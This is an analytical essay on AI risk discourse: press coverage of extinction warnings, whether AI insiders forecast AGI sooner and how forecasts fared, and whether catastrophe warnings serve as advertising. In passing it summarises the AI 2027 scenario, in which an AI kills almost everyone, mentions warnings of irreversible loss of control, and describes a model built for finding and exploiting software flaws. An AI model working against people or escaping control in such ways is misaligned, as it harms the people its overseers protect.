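Bareis places the peak of the frenzy in spring 2023, when two groups published warnings signed by famous names. The first, the pause letter of March 22, came from the Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks earlier, so the letter came out with an impressive list of supporters. Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

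The press and the public paid attention to a few signers, especially Musk and Tegmark, and largely treated the rest as a single group. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wanted to know what the others had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signers, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

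They signed to get developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought the letter was the only way to get so much media coverage. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, hoped it would give companies a justification for being cautious. These signers' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

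The letter got its signatories the attention they wanted, but it misrepresented what many of them believed. Most of those who answered did not expect catastrophe, though readers could have taken their signatures to mean that they did.

The signers who were interviewed may not represent the rest, because three-quarters of those contacted didn't contribute and the students had deliberately approached many people connected with MIT. By the time of the interviews, the letter had attracted fierce criticism, which may have led some signers to play down what they had once believed.

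On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Someone can sign a long letter while rejecting half its arguments, but that's much harder with a single sentence. What the March signers told Struckman and Kupiec is therefore weak evidence that the May signers didn't mean what they said. The May signers also asked for less than the March signers had, since they didn't call on any company to stop doing anything.

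Some coverage was sceptical from the first day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why people with such grave fears kept releasing and improving the technology. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. The Bulletin has itself warned about the catastrophic risk of nuclear war for decades.

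Bareis argues that the two letters drew attention to a speculative future and away from questions about misinformation and who controls AI. But many of the signers interviewed had signed to get such questions discussed, which complicates that account. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that specific harms such as fraud gained prominence alongside vague threats. But their data end on May 31, 2023, so they cover the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement.

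In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched newspapers in Sweden, Tegmark's home country, for opinion articles published from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Readers with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science classified each article by its main argument. Eleven dealt with long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats, 31 with short-term risk and 32 with no risk. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but those about short-term risk increased much more.

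Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four. People from industry wrote one on their own and two with academics. Politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. In Sweden, at least, extinction warnings on the opinion pages came mainly from academics rather than company executives.

The argument about distraction also began before either letter. On February 18, 2023, Göteborgs-Posten ran an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another whose title said that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish study, co-wrote the second article, so her colleagues classified it.

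### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the widest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 16,312 that reported at least one harm or possible harm, then summarised the harms and sorted them into categories. One article could fall into several categories. The table's second column gives the paper's results, and the third recalculates them as a share of all AI articles in the sample.

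| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harms | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The existential category includes human extinction, loss of control that leads to war, and AI that works against human interests. An article needed only one of these harms to count, so if the model sorted the articles correctly, fewer than 2.8 percent were mainly about extinction.

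The researchers checked 1,060 summaries and found that the model had put 14.6 percent in a category that made no sense. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably underrepresented. But existential risk would have to be almost twice as common as they found to match privacy as a subject, and about three and a half times as common to match economic risks such as job losses.

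Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries in more detail. Among 12,385 articles that reported harms, the two most common subjects were socioeconomic and environmental damage, and malicious use of AI. Socioeconomic and environmental damage appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles but 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Malicious use ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia.

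This classification groups extinction with other safety failures, which came up in about a fifth of American articles. In that category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. That share is therefore a poor measure of how common extinction stories were. The study also doesn't independently confirm the 27-country results, because both draw on the same database and cover the same months.

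None of this research counts AGI forecasts separately, so the share of news that deals with timelines is unknown. The newest articles in either sample date from October 2024. Coverage may look quite different now that AI can do much more, and the samples predate the September 2026 calls for a slowdown.

### Promotional and alarmist at once

Critics of the industry say that AI coverage is free advertising, while people who build AI often say it is bad publicity. Zachary Lipton, then a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and Nielsen has heard technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage and stories about killer robots.

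Nielsen thinks the research mostly supports the critics. Besides the British and Canadian findings, he cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Much of that research predates ChatGPT. Nielsen acknowledges that early work on British headlines found they alternated between presenting chatbots as solutions to society's problems and as an imminent danger.

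More recent data suggest that news organisations treat AI more gently than other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that mentioned it only in passing or had turned up in the search by mistake. The articles came from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to classify each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed.

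In North America, 33.1 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the comparison articles. In the other regions, between 12.8 and 14.7 percent of the AI articles were negative. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to convey a lesson about caution, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally gloomier tone of North American news. Journalists are harder on almost everything else than on AI, though an AI executive who reads mostly technology coverage may think they have singled it out.

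Both complaints can be fair, partly because the charge of promotion concerns who supplies the story and how many questions the reporter asks, while the charge of alarmism concerns tone. A reporter who prints an extinction warning from Altman without calling anyone else is open to both charges, because the warning is alarming and comes from an industry source. But the typical article in these samples is about a product, a business or a fairly ordinary harm.

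Extinction stories may still seem more common to readers than they are in content analyses, which count a front-page story the same as a paragraph on the business pages. People may also remember the few extinction stories better than other coverage.

Uncritical coverage can still be accurate. A reporter who repeated a company's claim in 2023 that AI would soon write much of its software did little to test it, but the claim was a good forecast. The British researchers counted who was speaking but didn't check whether the speakers turned out to be right.

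The counts also omit the share of danger stories that originate with AI companies, which is the figure that would best connect the two complaints. Ryazanov and colleagues measured warnings but did not sort the speakers by employer, and the British team's data, which includes that sorting, predates most of these warnings. A study that recorded both the warnings and the speakers' employers for the same articles would show how far the industry is responsible for the alarm its engineers complain about.

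## Whether people with money at stake predict AGI sooner, and how accurate they have been

An executive's forecast that AGI is two years away can't be checked until those two years have passed. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to test the common suspicion that commercial interest leads executives to give early dates.

If financial stakes lead people to exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive, people inside AI companies should predict earlier dates than outsiders do for the same milestone, and their predictions should turn out to be too early. An early date alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because insiders who turn out to be right probably knew something. Even a wrong prediction may reflect sincere enthusiasm rather than exaggeration.

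### Who expects AGI soonest

The heads of AI companies give early dates. In January 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that powerful AI was one to two years away, and Demis Hassabis has given 2030 as his estimate for AGI. Most other people whose forecasts researchers collect are more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The first report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the "vast majority" of forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

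In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

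The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster's 50 percent date was 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, an expert who held exactly the median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent.

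Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, which gives a rare view of what people below the chief executive think. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the research, describes its method. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults. The surveys asked when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do in the future.

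The survey method probably affects the size of the gap, but the gap is too large for the method alone to explain. The adults had volunteered for an online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet. They could also answer "don't know", as 12 to 21 percent did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

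More than half of employees also thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. This comparison is less useful than the one about a Nobel-level discovery, because each person was answering about a different job. A programmer and a nurse could agree completely about AI and still give very different answers about their own work.

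The two surveys asked about different milestones, and neither asked AI company staff and superforecasters the same question. In the table, a dash means that the survey didn't include that group or that its report gives no figure.

| Milestone | Anthropic staff | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% agree | – | – | 39% agree |
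| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | – | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

A person could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2028 and AGI in 2050, since a system could make a brilliant discovery in chemistry without being able to do the work of a good lawyer and a good accountant. Comparing the 91 percent with the 2050 date therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

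The panel's experts include some industry leaders. On both of the panel's questions, the experts gave slightly later dates than the superforecasters, whereas one might expect earlier dates if a stake in the industry were the main thing that shortened forecasts. There is still limited support for the idea that people with money at stake predict AGI sooner. Company leaders give earlier dates than most of the panel, and the staff of at least one company expect much faster progress than the public does.

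### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally the only group that had overestimated it, and only slightly.

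| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
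| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The biggest error is in the last row, where the median estimate from researchers who had all published at leading conferences was wrong by 28 years. Murphy and colleagues' panel came closer in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A mathematics institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

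Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. That is a bias towards early dates, but a much smaller error than the researchers made about mathematics. It is unknown whether the rule works over longer periods. If delays grow in proportion, Amodei's forecast of one to two years would become one to six, and powerful AI would arrive between 2027 and 2032.

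Todd's ranking has three limitations. A single acceleration in AI raised nearly all of his measures, so the six surprises may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. He also scored forecasters at a time that favoured the optimists. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that many experts had moved towards longer timelines in late 2025, when a similar exercise might have favoured the sceptics. And Todd published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has an interest in a result that makes the article look cautious. However, he reports his own misses in some detail, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high.

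Forecasters did much better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent and AI reached 72.6. They were furthest off on Cybench, which tests hacking skill, expecting 62 percent when AI reached 82. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. People seem to have predicted progress fairly well a few months ahead but badly over several years.

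An older tournament shows that people with good forecasting records can be very wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute later reported that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while experts in the field gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Neither group had an obvious financial reason to guess low.

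### Executives' dated predictions

Executives look much worse in a list of individual predictions than in Todd's ranking. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five forecasts that had been settled by September 2026. Only the one about an Olympiad medal had come true, and three of the four misses came from people who run AI companies.

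Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Early in 2026, he was predicting it for the end of that year or of 2027. The hype hypothesis predicts that dates will slip by a year each year like this, but Musk has also been late with rockets and cars, so the pattern is not specific to his AI predictions.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That didn't happen, at least across the software industry. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was mainly wrong about the date and how quickly other companies would follow. His error fits Todd's rule reasonably well.

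Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counts this as a miss. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), another amateur effort, gave it four out of ten, because some companies were using agents but few had changed their output much. The word "may" makes the prediction hard to refute, and forecasters can benefit from careful wording that leaves scorers room to disagree.

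Some executives' predictions came true. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights, and the mathematical results of 2026 plainly qualify. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an investor in AI, as one of the few people who foresaw those results. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus, one of AI's best-known critics, called it "pure fantasy".

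Collections like this exaggerate how often predictions fail because of how their editors choose entries. The Ledger records what it calls the loudest predictions, and people rarely get attention for saying that next year's model will be somewhat better. These collections also provide little evidence about AGI predictions, because apart from Musk's, most of the well-known dates haven't arrived, including Shane Legg's 2028 and Hassabis's 2030.

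Even past statements about AGI can be hard to score. Readers commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, argued about two forecasts that Amodei had made 18 months apart. One was for AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation, and the other was for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The predicted dates overlapped. One commenter saw no inconsistency, since these are different achievements and Amodei had expressed uncertainty about both. Another agreed but thought he had probably been too optimistic over the years.

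### Other reasons insiders expect AGI sooner

Money is only one possible cause of the gap between AI companies' AGI forecasts and everyone else's. Todd (2025) surveyed five kinds of expert on AGI and found only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses", although every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

Insiders may know more, since they see unreleased models and use AI all day. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent told Sacher and colleagues that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to Park, the researchers concluded that the groups differed in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Anthropic published this conclusion,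 which is convenient for the company, but the data fit it.

Employees largely didn't rate current AI more highly than the public did, which fits less well with the idea that they have inside knowledge. They might have rated it more highly if they had seen unreleased models far better than anything on sale. Perhaps they answered only about products that anyone can use. Their advantage may also lie in knowing how fast models have been improving, which matters more for predicting AI in 2030 than for rating it today.

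The share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose quickly, from 39 to 44 percent, when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24. This was the largest change in any of the answers. That same month, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The survey can't show that this caused the rise.

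Self-selection could produce the same gap even if nobody at an AI company owned shares, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Anthropic is an extreme case. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Its staff include people hoping to profit from its stock market listing and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Staff who share that fear probably expected rapid progress before they joined. If so, the 91 percent is better evidence of whom Anthropic hires than of how owning shares affects judgement.

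Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people for their AGI timelines before they join a laboratory, after they receive shares, and after they leave. If someone's timeline lengthened soon after they sold their shares, that would suggest the shares had influenced their forecast.

Social pressure is harder to measure and probably pushes some people toward earlier predictions and others toward later ones. An engineer who tells colleagues that AGI is 40 years away may sound uncommitted to their shared project, while a professor who says it is two years away may sound gullible. Todd says many people accused him of falling for chief executives' hype in his 2025 article, which he now thinks was too cautious.

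Researchers also made overconfident forecasts long before there were AI companies to own shares in. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a hobby website, quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Grants and reputations gave academics reasons to promise a lot, but enthusiasm for their own subject seems to be enough to make researchers predict early dates.

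### The market for independent forecasts

People outside the companies compete for readers, and the most successful forecast of recent years came from a small nonprofit. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. In it, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and soon has superintelligence. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control, though a handful of them end up with enormous power.

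Vice President JD Vance apparently read the paper within weeks of its publication. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, who was Kokotajlo.

The title made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Todd points out that 2027 was the authors' mode (the single most likely year), not their median (the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving). When an event might be delayed by decades, the mode can fall well before the median, so someone can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still expect it to arrive later.

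In December 2025 the authors published a new model that pushed their dates back by a few years. The delay also made news, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists the model alongside a headline that began "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. The authors' forecasts covered, among other things, the arrival of an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

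The next revision, on November 10, 2026, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts depend mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

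Todd calls the original scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's own update, so the project was grading itself. Revenue is easier to check, and there the forecast was too low, even though many people had considered it wild. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

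The scenario's authors had an obvious reason to prefer an early date, since dramatic scenarios attract readers. But if they had cared only about attention, they would hardly have published a model in December 2025 that undermined the scenario's title. Their incentives were presumably much the same in both years, while the evidence changed. The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his view even faster. 80,000 Hours reports that he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

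Skepticism about rapid AI progress also attracts readers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt even very good inventions slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say the essay "quickly became the most influential thing either of us had ever done". The response encouraged them to write more on the subject. They renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay and began turning the essay into a book for publication in 2027.

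That gives them a financial stake in the timing, because fewer people will want to read the book if AI transforms the economy before it comes out. But gaining subscribers doesn't seem to be their only aim. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they told the supporters this won them that they might have misunderstood the argument, which is about how AI spreads and doesn't require any one model to be weak.

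Good Judgment has a more direct commercial interest in caution, because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI would outperform them, and described the superforecasters as bullish about AI's chances. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary differed greatly from the full report, and recommended combining superforecasters with AI. That may be good advice, but one would also expect it from a company whose product AI might replace.

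Overconfidence is common among people on every side. The security researcher Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. If readers had judged their uncertainty well, about nine in ten ranges would contain the answer. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He saw the same pattern on every question.

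Incentives therefore don't all push towards early dates, although the largest sums do. Fortune describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, so a founder's stake in it is worth far more than an author could earn from a book or newsletter. Over the 18 months that Todd examined, the founders' forecasts were nevertheless off by less than those of the superforecasters, who had much less to gain. If money governed forecasts, the founders' should have been the least accurate.

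## Whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising

Many critics think AI companies' warnings that their own products could lead to catastrophe work as advertising, odd as that is as a way to promote a business. This claim is harder to test than a dated forecast, because a warning can be justified even if the disaster never comes. But the critics propose specific mechanisms, and outsiders can check some of the consequences.

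### Four ways a warning could help a company

A warning that a product could end civilisation implies that the product is powerful, which gives an investor who believes the warning a reason to think the company is valuable. Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" covers criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word with Cory Doctorow's jibe that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". The phrase means technology supposedly so good at making people buy things that investors rush to fund it, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's pitch to investors.

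*You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021) is about people who criticise technology, so applying Vinsel's term to executives stretches it a little. The investor Michael Burry has made the charge against executives directly. According to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026), he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were voicing apocalyptic fears to talk up their own price while they prepared to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations.

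Warnings of catastrophe can work as advertising only if buyers believe both that the technology is powerful enough to be frightening and that the version on sale is safe. Danger alone is not enough, since nerve gas is dangerous too and has few customers. A reputation for caution reassures buyers about safety, and it is worth more when people are more frightened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Quartz wrote that Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers read partly as "a positioning statement".

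Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If the strategy works, customers prefer the safer company and its rivals have to improve their own safety. The strategy also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep safety in the news.

Strict rules could also help a large company by hurting its smaller competitors. It can hire a team of lawyers and safety testers for almost nothing relative to its revenue, but the same expense could bankrupt a start-up. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said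 was harming start-ups. A law can spare small firms by applying only above a certain revenue or amount of computing.

A year later, safety-minded critics made nearly the opposite complaint after someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of proposals the company had promoted for months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. A large company might well prefer one national rule to many state ones. But anyone who treats both the state laws and the attempt to override them as proof of self-interest should say what conduct would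 count against that theory.

Warnings about distant dangers might also protect companies from liability for present ones. The essay *AGI Hype* compares policies aimed at AGI with policies aimed at today's narrower systems. If AGI never arrives, rules for today's systems limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI leave them free to profit from what they already sell. If AGI does arrive, the essay calls the effect on companies unclear under either policy. A company would therefore do best to steer legislators towards regulating AGI.

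That conclusion depends on treating "unclear" as if it made no difference. A rule that blocked the release of a powerful model would hurt its developer badly, whether or not the model counted as AGI. One reader of the essay also objected that a good law could address both present and feared harms, because they often arise in similar ways.

The complaint is widespread. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics of the 2023 extinction statement made it at the time. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made it in September 2026, when she told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while military AI was already being used to kill. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's related criticism of academics, that they deplore technology's harms in public but study the latest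 hyped invention instead of whatever is hurting people now.

### Older warnings and warnings from outsiders

Some people who give these warnings held the same views before they had a company to promote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic. One of his co-authors that year was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This history makes it unlikely that Amodei invented his fears for Anthropic's benefit, but he could still have commercial reasons for voicing them when he does.

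Scientists with no model to sell have given the same warnings. University professors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Hinton had held back from criticising companies while he worked at Google, which he left the month before he signed (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, more than 1,000 people backed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Academics can gain grants and fame from alarming claims, but those rewards don't depend on OpenAI's sales. Their agreement shows that informed people can hold these fears honestly, though not that any particular executive does.

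The 2023 letters also offer some evidence for the critics. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the leaders of the main AI companies, apart from Elon Musk, did not sign the letter asking for a pause, but later signed the statement that asked for no restrictions. Sam Altman had objected that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but does not call for a pause.

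### What each account predicts

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A costly signal is one that would hurt the sender unless they meant it. The extinction statement was close to cheap talk for the executives who signed it, so judging whether such warnings are sincere or salesmanship requires looking at what else the companies do and what other people find when they test the claims.

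| | If warnings are mainly advertising | If warnings are mainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They cluster around launches and fundraising | They follow new evidence of danger, which often comes from a new model |
| Outside tests | Testers find the alarming abilities exaggerated | Testers find roughly what the company described, apart from honest mistakes |
| Private opinion | Staff are calmer in private than the company is in public | Staff are at least as worried in private |
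| Remedies | The company wants rules that cost it little or hurt its rivals more | It also accepts limits on itself |
| Rising costs | The warnings soften | Some continue |

People cite the timing of warnings more than any other evidence, but it is the weakest evidence, because warnings would be expected around the launch of a powerful model whether they were sincere or meant as advertising.

Employees' private opinions are harder to observe but more informative. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Axios found many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and some questioned whether to train new ones at all. The most worried employees are probably the most likely to speak to a reporter, so the interviews aren't a representative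 survey, but they suggest that at least some staff don't privately dismiss their company's warnings.

Similar evidence comes from Pacing the Frontier, a statement that employees of the leading laboratories published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,200. A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter (267) are anonymous. An anonymous signature does nothing for the signer's reputation, although it does add to a total that a company might like to see. The request was also mild, since it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

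### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

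Anthropic's handling of Mythos was very good advertising. The company said the model was too powerful to sell, shared it with some of the best-known names in technology, and left everyone else unable to check the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The expert didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Marcus, who often criticizes AI companies, added that a system doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm.

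Government testers did get access. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so in simulated attacks that require many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute found the model could attack vulnerable networks much faster than a person could. The institute could not tell whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, which are the ones most people would worry about.

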